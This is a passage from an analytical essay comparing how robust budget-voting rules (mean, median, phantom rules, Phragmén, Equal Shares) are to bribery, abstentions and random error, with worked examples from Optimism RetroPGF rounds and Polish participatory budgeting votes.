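The ranking reverses if the briber picks voters carelessly. The next table gives estimates for GovXS's set-up, in which each voter has 200,000 tokens and the briber wants to raise an average project's share of the budget from 1.6% to 2.6%.

| Rule | Tokens in the cheapest attack | Tokens if randomly chosen voters switch to the project |
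|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Square root | about 150,000 | about 590,000 |
| Rescaled median | about 16,000 | about 2.4 million |
| Majoritarian phantoms | about 15,000 | about 1.8 million |

Under the rescaled median, the cheapest attack slightly changes 14 ballots, all at or above the middle when ballots are sorted by their votes for that project. The careless attack switches 12 whole ballots. It wastes most of the tokens raising votes far above the target and also bribes some voters who were already above it.

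A program that changed ballots without regard to their order would therefore compute high bribery costs for the median and phantom rules. This could explain why majoritarian phantoms ranked above the mean rule. Averaging over many random profiles, as GovXS did, would not have this effect by itself, because the average of the true minimum costs would still be low for the median rules. Checking the code would settle the question. GovXS describes its simulator as open-source in its forum thread and invites anyone interested to get in touch.

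Majoritarian phantoms also beat the rescaled median, and careless bribes do not explain why. The two rules give similar results on the Round 4 ballots. The leading project would get 1,394,006 OP under majoritarian phantoms and 1,457,783 OP under the rescaled median, and the middle project would get 11,909 OP and 11,345 OP respectively. Rules this similar should cost about the same to attack, and Briman and colleagues call the advantage over the median rules "often modest". Rescaling may account for part of the advantage, because on these ballots it magnifies every change in a median by about 9%.

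### Abstentions

GovXS's control experiment looked for the largest increase an attacker could achieve by choosing a given number of voters to remove. On the artificial ballots, the square-root and mean rules were the hardest to attack, and the two median rules were clearly weaker. On the real Round 4 ballots, the same experiment found that ten abstentions could produce a 30% rise.

The median rules' weakness here casts further doubt on their strength in the bribery experiments. One bribed voter can shift a median as far as two abstentions do, so five bribes could replace the ten abstentions, and each might change only a small part of a ballot. If an attacker can choose which voters to bribe, bribery is usually cheap under a rule where a few abstentions bring a large gain.

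The figure of ten abstentions is also more realistic than any bribery cost for Round 4, because voters in that round could abstain but could not give more tokens to an individual project. The attacker would still have needed to know all the other ballots.

Briman and colleagues report that the majoritarian phantoms rule had the highest control cost, including when they deleted voters from the Round 4 data. If so, it needed more removals than the mean rule, even though its results are close to those of the medians. The choice of project may explain this, because the gaps between votes differ from project to project, and the most exposed project under a median can be far easier to help than a typical one. Under the mean rule, an attacker needs at least 25 removals for a 30% rise, whichever project they choose. GovXS refers only to the attacker's "preferred project" and Briman and colleagues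 only to a "specific target project", and neither explains how the project was chosen.

### When every voter joins the attack

The highest scores in Yu and colleagues' simulations come from what they call project attacks, in which projects ask their supporters to concentrate their votes. The square-root rule scored about 0.25, the mean between 9,050 and 9,250, and the median between 9,140 and 9,300. Yu and colleagues conclude that the mean and the median are highly vulnerable to coordinated attacks.

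One can work out from these scores how many voters took part. Each of the 374 projects starts with about 0.27% of the budget, so the squares of the starting shares add up to about 27. A score of 9,200 requires changes whose squares add up to about 2,500, as when one project gains 50 percentage points. As in the voter attacks, each attacker leaves half their tokens scattered over the other projects, so one project can reach half the budget under the mean rule only if all 133 voters back it. Yu and colleagues describe their attacks as using the minimum number of participants, but here every voter took part.

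When all the ballots are the same, the mean and the median give the same result, so the project ends up with the same share under both rules. The median's average score is still slightly higher, about 9,233 compared with 9,166, because the shares before the attack were slightly more even under the median, which makes the score's denominator smaller. Yu and colleagues instead interpret the higher score as a sign that the median is more vulnerable to large attacks.

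The square-root rule's score of 0.25 must come from a much smaller attack. If all 133 voters had cast the same concentrated ballots, the rule would have given the favourite project about 5% of the budget, for a score of about 80. The share is that low only because each ballot also scatters tokens across other projects. The square roots of its 373 entries of 0.01 add up to 37, while the square root of the favourite's 3.79 tokens is 1.9. If the voters had left the other projects blank, all three rules would have given the favourite the whole budget, with scores of about 36,000 or more.

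A fair comparison would use the same number of attackers under every rule. Stanford Blockchain Club's *Optimism RPGF Evaluation*, the project's public dashboard, lets users upload their own ballots or generate random ones, but its introduction lists quadratic voting, the mean and "max voting", not the median.

### Ballots with blanks

Both teams' artificial voters support every project, which helps the square-root rule in two ways.

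The rule gives extra weight to widely spread ballots. Against voters who each support $k$ projects equally, an attacker who puts everything on one small project gains less than under the mean rule, by a factor of about $\sqrt k$. That factor is about 8 with 63 projects and 19 with 374, so the rule looks better the more projects a simulation includes. Real voters support fewer projects. With about 150 projects on a ballot, as in Round 3, the factor would be 12, instead of the 25 that ballots covering all 643 projects would give.

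A single voter leaving a project blank is enough to reverse the ranking of the square-root and mean rules for small bribes. On GovXS's artificial ballots, moving 100 tokens to an average project brings it at most about 80 OP under the square-root rule and 100 OP under the mean rule. If just one voter had left the project blank, moving 100 of that voter's tokens to it would bring about 600 OP under the square-root rule, because the square root rises steeply near zero, but still 100 OP under the mean rule.

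In practice, badgeholders left many projects blank. Agora's voting site shows the security tool Arbiter on 38 ballots in Round 3, and Agora itself, a much better-known project, on 88. According to Optimism's forum post *RetroPGF Experimentation*, an advantage of the quorum median is that badgeholders need to vote only on their areas of expertise and can leave other projects blank.

In *Simulating RetroPGF3 Voting and Funding Allocations*, an earlier forum simulation of Round 3, voters could also leave projects blank because they stopped voting when they ran out of tokens. In its base case, 451 projects reached the quorum and received an average of 66,507 OP each. In the real round, 501 projects received money.

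The converted Round 4 ballots do not fill this gap, because a project with any activity gets something from almost every voter. The smallest plain median for any project was 0.19 OP, so at least half the voters gave something to each project. Briman and colleagues describe the Round 4 ballots as the only fully available set of real ballots. But Optimism's post had already suggested using the anonymised, mostly blank ballots from Round 3 to test how other rules would change the results.

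## Worst-case cost and expected change

GovXS averaged the cost of bribery over many random profiles. Such an average sounds like an expected cost, but within each profile the program was still looking for the cheapest attack. The term "worst case" runs together three separate questions:

- Does the attacker know all the ballots, or change them blindly?
- Is the profile the most fragile one possible, a typical one, or the actual one from a particular vote?
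- Does the measure report the largest effect (or the lowest cost), or the average?

The four measures answer them as follows.

| Measure | Who changes the ballots | Profile | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery cost | an attacker who sees them all | given | the fewest tokens that reach a target |
| Control cost | an attacker who sees them all | given | the fewest voters that reach a target |
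| Voter extractable value | an attacker who sees them all | given | the largest effect of one voter |
| Expected deviation | chance | given | the average effect |

All four take the profile as given, so each can be stated for the worst profile or for a typical one. Even when a bribery cost is averaged over random profiles, the attacker still sees every ballot in each profile.

The word "average" causes the same trouble in statistics. Chakraborty, Luo and Barber (2026), in *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation*, call an estimator worst-case stable if changing any one data point, in any dataset, moves the result by no more than a set amount. Their average-case stability averages the change over which data point is changed, but the limit must still hold for every dataset. They also mention another kind, which averages over random datasets.

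A median's sensitivity to losing one voter depends more on the full set of votes than on which voter leaves. Suppose that 73 of 146 voters put everything on project A, the other 73 give it nothing, and one voter then drops out. A's median share is 0% if that voter was a supporter and 100% otherwise, so any voter's departure decides the result. Two separate random choices of dropout give opposite results half the time, so the average difference between them is 50 percentage points. Under the mean rule, it is 0.34 points.

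### What seeing the ballots is worth

Under the mean rule, raising a project's average vote by $d$ tokens costs $nd$ tokens on every profile, so an attacker gains nothing from seeing the ballots.

Under the plain median, the cost depends on how many voters are near the middle. Let $f$ be the fraction of voters per token close to the median $M$, so that an interval of $u$ tokens there contains about $nfu$ votes. To raise the median to $M+d$, a briber has to lift every vote between $M$ and $M+d$ up to $M+d$. A vote at $M+u$ needs $d-u$ more tokens, so the total is

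$$
\text{bribery cost}\approx\int_0^d nf\,(d-u)\,du=\frac{nfd^2}{2}.
$$

Dividing by $nd$, the cost under the mean rule, gives $fd/2$, which is half the proportion of voters who lie between the old median and the new one. If 10% of voters lie there, the bribe costs 5% as much under the median rule as under the mean rule. Halving the target change cuts the cost to a quarter under the median rule and to a half under the mean rule.

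The formula assumes that several votes lie between $M$ and $M+d$. For very small targets, the middle vote's own $d$ tokens matter too. If $n$ is odd and voters choose their votes independently, each of the $(n-1)/2$ votes above the median lies within $d$ of it with probability of about $2fd$, and then needs $d/2$ tokens on average. The expected cost is

$$
d+\frac{n-1}{2}\cdot 2fd\cdot\frac d2=d+\frac{(n-1)fd^2}{2}.
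$$

This is an average over random profiles, yet it is still far below $nd$ when $fd$ is small and $n$ is large.

Suppose 101 voters have 1,000 tokens each, and a project's median vote is 50 tokens. A briber wants to raise the median to 60, a gain of one percentage point of the budget.

| Votes on the project | Cost under the plain median |
|---|---|
| The next vote above 50 is at least 60 | 10 |
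| One vote at each number from 0 to 100 | 55 |
| Drawn at random between 0 and 100 | about 60 on average |
| All the votes above the middle one are also 50 | 510 |

The mean rule would require 1,010 tokens for the same gain on any of these profiles.

Now suppose that the briber cannot see the ballots and pays a random fraction $q$ of the voters to add $t$ tokens each to the project, with $t$ at least $d$. The bribe lifts a vote past $M+d$ only if the vote was less than $t$ tokens below that level. If voters are evenly spread over that range, about $qnft$ votes cross, and the briber needs $nfd$ of them. Hence $qt=d$, and the total cost is

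$$
nqt=nd,
$$

the same as under the mean rule. In the example with one vote at each number, seeing the ballots cuts the cost from about 1,010 tokens to 55. Secrecy can therefore bring the median's resistance to small bribes up to roughly the mean's level, but on such a profile it cannot lift it much higher. (Blindly buying whole ballots, as in the careless attack on GovXS's set-up, would cost more.)

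### One random voter

Suppose one randomly chosen voter in that example adds ten tokens to the project. The mean rises by $10/101$, or about 0.1 tokens, whoever the voter is. The median rises by one token if the voter's original vote was between 41 and 50, as it was for ten of the 101 voters. Otherwise it stays at 50, so its average rise is also about 0.1 tokens.

The two averages agree in general because adding the same small amount $\delta$ to every voter's ballot raises both the mean and the median by $\delta$. The effects of the $n$ individual changes therefore add up to $\delta$ and average $\delta/n$ under both rules. Under the mean rule all voters have an equal effect, while under the median only the middle voter has any. Changing one random ballot usually leaves the median where it was, which may make the rule look robust, but an attacker who sees the ballots can target those in the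 middle. With ten tokens, such an attacker can raise the median in the example from 50 to 54, about 40 times as far as the mean would rise.

Lai and Bayraktar (2018), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators*, study an attacker of this kind, who sees the whole dataset and can change every number in it, as long as the average change is at most $\eta$. They measure how much the estimate moves per unit of $\eta$ as $\eta$ shrinks to zero. This rate is 1 for the mean, the lowest possible among the standard estimators of a central value that they analyse. For a weighted average of sorted data, the rate is $N$ times the largest weight, where $N$ is the number of data points. The median of an odd number of points puts all its weight on one of them, so its rate is $N$.

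That score applies only to very small bribes. In the example, the first token moves the median 101 times as far as it moves the mean, but 55 tokens move the median only about 18 times as far as the mean, because the briber has to raise the votes of more and more voters at once.

Lai and Bayraktar also show that protection against this attacker conflicts with protection against outliers. The mean is best against many small, well-placed changes, but a single outlier can move it a long way. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, falls between the mean and the median. If organisers drop a fifth of 145 votes at each end, 87 remain and the score is $145/87$, or about 1.7. In the running example with five voters, dropping the highest and lowest votes for A leaves 10, 20 and 30. Raising their average by ten takes 30 tokens, compared with ten for the median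 and 50 for the mean.

### Errors in every ballot

The median also looks less stable than the mean if every voter makes a small error. If the votes are so far apart that the errors do not change their order, the median shifts by the middle voter's full error, while the mean shifts by the average of all the errors. If the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the mean's error has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt n$, which is about a twelfth of the median's with 145 voters.

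When errors change the order of the votes, they partly average out in the median too. In the example with 101 voters, errors with a standard deviation of five tokens would typically move the mean by about 0.5 tokens and the median by about 1.7.

Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, find a similar contrast in estimating a true value from random data. In the older model of contamination, some fraction of the data may be completely wrong. The mean is very sensitive to such errors, so statisticians need methods such as the median. Chao and Dobriban instead let every data point shift slightly, even in a coordinated way. They prove that, for normally distributed data, no estimator has a lower worst-case squared error than the mean, whatever the size of the shift.

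The median is therefore the better choice when a typing error adds three zeros to one vote, while the mean is better when a hundred voters are each slightly unsure of their numbers.

### The breakdown point

Much of the median's reputation for robustness comes from the breakdown point, a measure that goes back to Frank Hampel's work in 1968. One version, described in *Robustness of deepest projection regression functional* (2018), is the smallest fraction of data points that someone must replace to move an estimate beyond any limit. This fraction is $1/n$ for the mean, because one sufficiently extreme value is enough, and $\lfloor(n+1)/2\rfloor/n$, or about half, for the median.

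In a second version, which *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) attributes to Donoho and Huber, the attacker adds arbitrary data points instead of replacing existing ones. Replacement corresponds to bribery and addition to control, but both versions count data points and ignore how far each one moves. The attacker sees the data and can choose any values for the points they add or replace.

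Neither version applies directly to a budget, because no project can receive more than 100%. *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces* (2025) points out that when distances have an upper limit, the breakdown point does not exist and every estimator would count as robust. One can adapt the idea by counting how many voters must change their ballots to give a project the whole budget.

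The ranking reverses when the target is the whole budget. If none of 145 voters supports a project, all 145 would have to switch everything to it under the mean rule, but 73 would be enough under the plain median. The median requires more voters to switch than the mean only when the target is below half the budget, as in the earlier 1% example. In statistics, the median's advantage is that it resists arbitrarily large data points, but a ballot with a fixed number of tokens already rules those out.

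A high breakdown point is not enough to make a good rule, either. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes that an estimator that always returns the same number has a breakdown point of 1, the highest possible. Similarly, a voting rule that always splits the budget equally has an infinite bribery cost, but only because it ignores the votes.

Hampel also proposed local-shift sensitivity, which comes closer to measuring the effect of a small bribe. *The Derivative of Influence Function, Location Breakdown Point, Group Leverage* (2016) defines it as the difference between a data point's influence at two positions, divided by the distance between them. It is 1 for the mean but infinite for the median, because a point's influence on the median jumps as the point crosses the middle. Statisticians have used this measure far less than the breakdown point, which may be partly why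 the median's sensitivity to small, well-placed changes is less familiar than its resistance to outliers.

### How often a random change succeeds

Voting theorists have asked how often a random change succeeds, mostly for elections with one winner. They start from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s, which covers rules that choose one winner from voters' rankings and allow at least three options to win. Under any such rule, unless one voter dictates the result, there is some profile (a set of rankings, one per voter) in which a voter gains by misreporting. Such profiles might be too rare to matter.

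Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, proved that profitable misreports are not that rare. They assume that every ranking of three options is equally likely, then replace a random voter's ranking with a random one. Let $\epsilon$ be the smallest fraction of profiles whose outcome must change to turn the rule into a dictatorship or a rule with only two possible winners. The replacement then benefits the voter with probability at least $C\epsilon^6/n$, where $C$ is a constant and $n$ is the number of voters.

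Their proof assumes that random changes rarely succeed. The choice between two options then hardly depends on what voters think of the third. One can use such a rule to build another that compares the options in pairs and rarely produces a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Earlier work had shown that a rule of this second kind must be close to a dictatorship or almost always rank one particular option first or last.

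Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel extended the result to four or more options in *The Geometry of Manipulation* (2009), for rules that treat all options alike. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed that condition. With $k$ options, they prove that a random profile gives some voter a chance to gain with a probability of at least

$$
\frac{\epsilon^{15}}{10^{39}\,n^{67}\,k^{166}} .
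$$

Theorists call this bound non-negligible because it shrinks polynomially in $n$ and $k$, not exponentially. But for 100 voters, $n^{67}$ alone is $10^{134}$, so the guarantee is too weak to matter in practice for a funding round. Mossel and Rácz say their bound is not tight and they did not try to optimise it. Friedgut and colleagues' constant $C$ is also extremely small, although they obtain a reasonable one for rules that treat all options alike.

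These results do not carry over directly to dividing a budget. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies when voters can rank the outcomes in any order. Friedgut and colleagues cite Moulin's work, on which the moving-phantom rules are based, as an example of avoiding the theorem by restricting preferences. Moving-phantom rules are strategyproof for voters who judge outcomes by L1 distance, so a random misreport never helps such a voter.

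Under the mean rule, by contrast, random misreports often help the voter, but only slightly. With two projects and a large electorate of $n$ voters, the outcome is close to 50–50 if every split of a ballot is equally likely. A voter who wants 70% for A then gains by voting for any larger percentage, which a random ballot does 30% of the time. Averaged over all voters, a random misreport helps about one time in four, however large the electorate, but it moves less than $1/n$ of the budget. Assessing a budget vote therefore requires knowing how much money moves as well as how often misreports succeed. The frequency is informative by itself in a single-winner election because a successful change there alters the whole outcome.

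### How many voters can sway an outcome

Other work studies how likely it is that a coalition of a given size can change the winner. Xia (2022), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, argues that we learn little about an election from the most fragile profile, because under any rule that can elect more than one candidate, some profile allows a single voter to change the winner. In budget votes, however, the most fragile profile does distinguish the mean rule from majoritarian phantoms, under which one ballot can move the entire budget.

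Xia proves that if all rankings are equally likely, the probability that some coalition of at most $B$ voters can change the winner is of the order

$$
\min\left\{\frac{B}{\sqrt n},\,1\right\}
$$

for many common rules. Random votes typically leave the winner ahead by a number of votes of the order of $\sqrt n$, and a coalition has to overcome that lead. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (2012) had already examined what happens when the coalition is about that size. As Xia summarises the result, its power grows smoothly as it passes through multiples of $\sqrt n$. With 145 voters, $\sqrt n$ is about 12.

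The square-root result depends on an evenly divided electorate. If voters lean clearly towards one candidate, a coalition is very unlikely to succeed unless it contains a substantial fraction of all voters. Xia also considers someone who can first alter a small fixed percentage of the votes. After that, even one more voter has a real chance of deciding the outcome, however large the election.

The square-root result also holds for majoritarian phantoms in the earlier two-project case, where every voter backs one project and the majority's choice takes the whole budget. If each of 145 voters chooses by tossing a coin, the vote ends 73–72 about 13% of the time, and one bribed ballot can then move the whole budget. A randomly chosen voter who switches sides moves 6.6% of the budget on average, compared with 0.69% under the mean rule, so the median-type rule is worse here under random change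 as well as under attack.

If each voter instead has a 60% chance of favouring A, a random switch moves about 0.35% of the budget on average, half as much as under the mean rule. The rule now looks more stable than the mean rule under random switches, but a briber can still move much more of the budget with the same number of ballots. A typical result is 87–58, and switching 15 ballots gets the whole budget for B, whereas the same switches would move 10% of it under the mean rule.

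### The same margin, different risks

A worst-case number also does not show how many ways there are to achieve the change. Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2022), in *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners*, treat each Formula 1 season as an election in which every race ranks the drivers. In 2007 and 2008, the champion won by a single point. After about five random swaps of neighbouring drivers over the 2007 season, the champion would have lost the title 22% of the time. The 2008 champion was also vulnerable to small changes, but remained clearly the most likely winner even after many swaps. Over 38 seasons, the winning margin and the resistance to noise had a correlation of 0.66, so the margin was only a rough guide to how well a win would withstand random changes.

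In their simulated elections, rules that use whole rankings generally withstood noise best, and plurality voting, which counts only first choices, did worst. An earlier paper, *On the Robustness of Winners* (2020), suggests recounting the votes or re-examining the election if a few random swaps would often change the winner.

The same difference can occur in budget votes. Suppose a project receives 145 votes: 72 of 49 tokens, one of 50 and 72 of 60. Raising the median from 50 to 60 costs ten tokens, and it would still cost ten if the 72 lowest votes were 0 instead of 49. But if a random voter adds 11 tokens by mistake, the median rises to 60 about half the time with the first set of votes and only one time in 145 with the second. The two sets therefore have the same bribery cost but different expected deviations.

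### Matching the measure to the threat

The expected deviation is the right measure for honest error, provided the random changes resemble the errors voters make. Organisers can simulate typing errors by changing a few entries a lot, uncertain judgement by changing every entry a little, and missed deadlines by removing whole ballots. Because the mean and the median can have the same average deviation, reporting the chance of a large change also helps.

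To measure the danger from a briber who knows little about the ballots, one can fix a plan, such as paying 20 random voters to add a certain amount, and calculate how often it reaches the target over many profiles. The lowest possible cost would exaggerate this danger under a median rule. The expected deviation would understate it, because random errors partly cancel out while bribes all push in the same direction.

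Bribery cost, control cost and voter extractable value fit the case of an attacker who sees the ballots in time to change them. That can happen if votes are public before the deadline or if an insider leaks them. After the vote, organisers can calculate the same costs from the actual ballots and check the projects whose results depended on very few tokens.

Choosing a rule for a future vote requires evaluating it on a range of profiles, and the average cost over them can still overstate the rule's resistance to bribery. An attacker with a stake in many projects can wait to see which one has a large gap in the votes just above its median. If votes are random and an average of three lie between a project's median and the attacker's target, about 5% of projects have none there. Among 500 projects, the attacker could then raise the median to the target in any of about 25 by bribing a single voter.

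## When a project is either funded or not

A city usually funds a project in full or not at all, so most small changes to the ballots have no effect. But sometimes one more vote gets a project its full funding, much as a 17th vote could in Optimism's Round 3. The bribery cost of a losing project is how far it is from having enough votes to be funded.

### Approval ballots and three rules

Voters in these elections usually mark every project they approve of, instead of dividing tokens. A briber adds or removes such marks, so costs count approvals. Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting*, give an example with ten voters and a budget of 10. With invented names for the projects, it looks like this:

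| Project | Price | Voters who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | 7 | 1 to 6 |
| Library corner | 4 | 7 to 10 |
| Bike racks | 3 | 4 to 6 |
| Trees | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| Mural | 2 | 1 |

The most common rule, greedy by approvals, starts with the most approved project and works down the list, funding whatever still fits in the budget. Here it funds the playground, skips the library corner because only 3 units remain, and spends those on the bike racks. The four voters who wanted the library corner are 40% of the electorate and get nothing.

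Two other rules, Phragmén and Equal Shares, aim to represent such minorities. Both give every voter an imaginary bank account. Under Phragmén, the accounts start empty and fill at the same steady rate. As soon as a project's supporters together have enough money for it, and it fits in the remaining budget, they buy it and their accounts drop to zero. When every voter in the example has 1 unit, the supporters of the library corner, the bike racks and the trees can buy those projects. The playground's six supporters would need 7/6 of a unit each, but by then only 1 unit of the budget is left, which is too little for the playground.

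Equal Shares instead divides the whole budget among the voters at the start. Let project $p$ have price $k_p$ and supporters $S_p$, and let $b_i$ be the money left in voter $i$'s account. The rule looks for the fraction $\rho$ that solves

$$
\sum_{i\in S_p}\min\bigl(b_i,\ \rho\,k_p\bigr)=k_p .
$$

Each supporter pays the fraction $\rho$ of the price, or whatever they have left if that is less. In each round the rule funds the project with the smallest $\rho$. In the example, each voter starts with 1 unit. Four voters buy the library corner, each paying a quarter of its price. Three buy the bike racks, each paying a third, and two buy the trees, each paying half. The playground has the most supporters, but they have only 6 units between them.

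Equal Shares can stop even when the unspent budget would pay for another project. Suppose one more voter joins and approves only the mural. Each of the 11 voters now starts with 10/11 of a unit, and no group of supporters can pay for its project. Organisers therefore add a completion step, such as topping up all the accounts until enough projects become affordable.

### How close a losing project came

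Boehmer and colleagues wanted cities to be able to tell the proposers of losing projects what would have changed the result. They measure how much lower a project's price would have had to be for it to win, or how many extra approvals, or supporters who approve nothing else, it would have needed.

The first two are easy to find under greedy by approvals. The project's price must fall to the amount left when the rule reaches it, so the library corner would have to cost 3 instead of 4. To gain enough approvals, the project must overtake the purchase that first left too little money for it. For the library corner, that purchase is the playground, and overtaking it takes two or three more approvals, depending on how the rule breaks ties.

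Under the other two rules, the result also depends on who adds the approvals. Suppose that the mural loses all ties under Equal Shares. Two extra approvals are enough if they come from voters 2 and 3, who then join voter 1 in buying the mural before the trees are considered. No other pair works. Voters 7 and 8, for example, would already have spent everything on the library corner. One in six ways to add three approvals succeeds. Any four extra approvals are enough, because five supporters can buy the mural before the library corner's four supporters spend anything.

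Boehmer and colleagues define the optimist's measure as the smallest number of added approvals that can work, and the pessimist's measure as the smallest number that always works. A middle measure is the smallest number that works at least half the time when random voters add the approvals. For the mural, the optimist's measure is two and the other measures are both four.

The optimist's number is quick to compute: one runs the rule as usual and, in each round, adds the project's richest non-supporters until their money would cover the shortfall. The pessimist's number is harder, because one has to find the largest group of new supporters that still falls short in every round. Boehmer and colleagues prove that checking this is coNP-complete under Phragmén, roughly as hard as an NP-complete problem. But many voters have identical account balances throughout, so one can group them and let a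 standard optimisation program choose how many to take from each group. This worked on real data. For the random version, Boehmer and colleagues simulated the additions, raising the number of approvals until the project won at least half the time.

The measures were tested on 551 real votes from Pabulib, a public library of participatory budgeting data. Under Equal Shares, completed with Phragmén, 3,639 projects lost. For about a tenth of them, the pessimist's number was almost twice the optimist's. The typical advantage of choosing the voters was smaller. With an average gap, a project with 100 approvals that could win with 25 well-placed extra ones would need about 36 from random voters. As a project gains approvals, its chance of winning usually jumps from almost zero to almost 100% within a narrow range.

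A campaign can also ask a project's existing supporters to approve nothing else, so nobody has to vote for a project they dislike. Under Equal Shares, this keeps the supporters' money available and would have given 44% of losing projects (1,605 of 3,639) at least an even chance of winning. Under greedy by approvals, it only lowers rivals' scores, yet it would have helped 24% of losing projects (862 of 3,581). It almost never rescued a project that would otherwise have needed to double its approvals.

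A project can lose if too many of its supporters drop their other approvals. In one vote under the greedy rule, a project was almost certain to win if a few supporters did this, but lost if many did. The dropped approvals can change the order in which the rule considers rival projects, so a different rival may get the money.

The Polish town of Wieliczka used Equal Shares in 2023 to spend a million złoty on environmental projects, the rule's first use in a real vote. There were 6,586 voters and 64 projects. Three of the losers show how the measures can disagree:

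| | Project 21 | Project 18 | Project 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price in złoty | 100,000 | 51,000 | 16,500 |
| Approvals | 496 | 163 | 140 |
| Extra votes needed | about 3% | about 25% | about 15% |
| Price cut needed | 20% | about 20% | 70% |
| Supporters who would have to approve nothing else | under 10% | even all of them would not be enough | about as few as for project 21 |

Each voter's equal part of the million was about 152 złoty. Project 18's supporters therefore started with less than 25,000 złoty in total and did not reach 51,000 even with the top-ups in the completion step, so the project needed new voters. Project 67's supporters started with about 21,000 złoty, more than its price, but spent almost all of it on more popular projects first. That project could have won by persuading a few of its existing supporters.

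### Random changes to approvals

A project can also win or lose by accident, because many residents don't read through a long list of proposals and a small error can decide a close vote. In *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes*, Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023) measured how often random changes to approvals alter the outcome.

With $n$ voters and $m$ projects, there are $nm$ possible approvals, and $r$ of them can be flipped in $\binom{nm}{r}$ ways. If a project wins in $x$ of those altered profiles, its chance of winning after $r$ random flips is

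$$
\frac{x}{\binom{nm}{r}} .
$$

Counting $x$ exactly is intractable in general for all the rules studied, even with a single voter. Under greedy by approvals, even deciding whether $x$ can be above zero for some number of flips up to a limit is NP-complete. This is hard because the best bribe may promote a project other than the briber's favourite. If a cheap rival moves ahead of an expensive one, the expensive one may no longer fit, and the money it would have used may go to the favourite. In the hardest cases, the favourite wins only if earlier projects leave exactly its price unspent. Choosing which projects to promote then means finding numbers that add up to a given total, which is a well-known NP-complete problem.

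Boehmer and colleagues therefore used sampling in their experiments. At a noise level of 5%, each voter's decision on each project has a 5% chance of being redrawn at random, in a way meant to keep the expected number of approvals on the ballot the same. They generated 100 random versions of each of 460 real votes at every noise level from 1% to 25%. The table gives the percentage of votes whose outcome changed in more than half of the random versions at a given noise level or a lower one. It includes a second greedy rule, which ranks projects by approvals divided by price.

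| Rule | 5% noise | 10% noise | 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy by approvals | 3.7% | 7.4% | 16.7% |
| Greedy by approvals per cost | 8.9% | 14.6% | 27.8% |
| Phragmén | 10.2% | 18.7% | 32.8% |
| Equal Shares | 16.3% | 26.3% | 40.7% |

The greedy rules are more stable because an outcome changes only if projects swap places in the ranking, and few swaps change which projects are funded. Under Phragmén and Equal Shares, one extra approval also changes how much money several voters have left for later rounds.

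These percentages count any change, even one small project replacing another. Under every rule, more than 95% of the funded projects on average kept their money even at 25% noise. The ranking of the rules depends on how Equal Shares spends its leftover money. The figures above use top-ups followed by the greedy rule. With a different completion method, which treats voters as slightly in favour of projects they did not approve, 114 of the 460 outcomes were fragile at 25% noise, fewer than the 128 under greedy by approvals per cost. With top-ups alone, 223 were fragile.

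The most fragile outcome under greedy by approvals came from a 2019 vote in the Warsaw neighbourhood of Wrzeciono-Młociny. A project priced at 185,472 złoty had 268 approvals and lost, while one priced at 30,000 had 269 and won. A briber who knew the ballots could have got the expensive project funded by changing two approvals. Flipping about 102 approvals at random, or 0.24% of all the possible approvals, gave it a 52.5% chance of being funded. When the expensive project won, another project with 209 approvals almost always lost its funding, although its own support had hardly changed.

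In another vote, two winning projects had 458 and 555 approvals, and two losing projects had 457 and 554. A little noise brought all four to about a 50% chance of being funded, and more noise didn't change that. Boehmer and colleagues suggest that a city could treat such projects as tied and either choose among them on other grounds or fund them all.

It is hard to guess which votes are fragile. In tests of Equal Shares, fragility had almost no correlation with the number of voters, the number of projects or the size of the budget. A vote can also be fragile under one rule and safe under others. In the Warsaw neighbourhood of Sielce in 2019, nine projects had between 290 and 303 approvals, so greedy by approvals gave an unstable result. The other three rules gave stable results, partly because the nine projects had very different prices.

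### Removing rival projects

So far we have kept the set of projects on the ballot fixed, but it can change. City officials may reject a proposal on formal grounds, a proposer may miss the deadline, or a group of activists may agree to hold some of their ideas back for a year. Any of these can determine whether an unrelated project is funded.

Schierreich and Sornat illustrate this with six projects and a budget of 63. The table lists the projects in the order greedy by approvals reaches them.

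| Project | Price | Approvals | Money left before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | 50 | 4 | 63 | funded |
| $p_2$ | 20 | 3 | 13 | too expensive |
| $p_4$ | 10 | 3 | 13 | funded |
| $p_3$ | 5 | 2 | 3 | too expensive |
| $p_6$ | 3 | 2 | 3 | funded |
| $p_5$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | too expensive |

If $p_6$ had not been on the ballot, 3 units would have been left for $p_5$, and it would have won. Removing $p_1$ or $p_4$ would also have worked, so removing one of the five rivals at random would have succeeded 60% of the time. A lower price would not have helped $p_5$, because no money was left by the time the rule reached it. With one more approval, $p_5$ would have tied with $p_6$ and won, because the example breaks ties by project number.

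Removing a rival can also hurt a project. *Participatory Budgeting Project Strength via Candidate Control* gives an example with a budget of 2. The first project costs 1 and has three approvals, the second costs 2 and has two approvals, and the third costs 1 and has one approval. The greedy rule funds the first and the third. If the first is removed, the second uses up the whole budget and the third is not funded.

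To find the fewest removals under a greedy rule, one can go through the projects in the rule's order and keep track of every amount of money that could be left. Let $D_j(\beta)$ be the smallest number of removals among the first $j$ projects that leaves exactly $\beta$, and let $k_j$ be the price of project $j$. Then

$$
D_j(\beta)=\min\Bigl\{D_{j-1}(\beta+k_j),\ \ D_{j-1}(\beta)+[\beta\ge k_j]\Bigr\},
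$$

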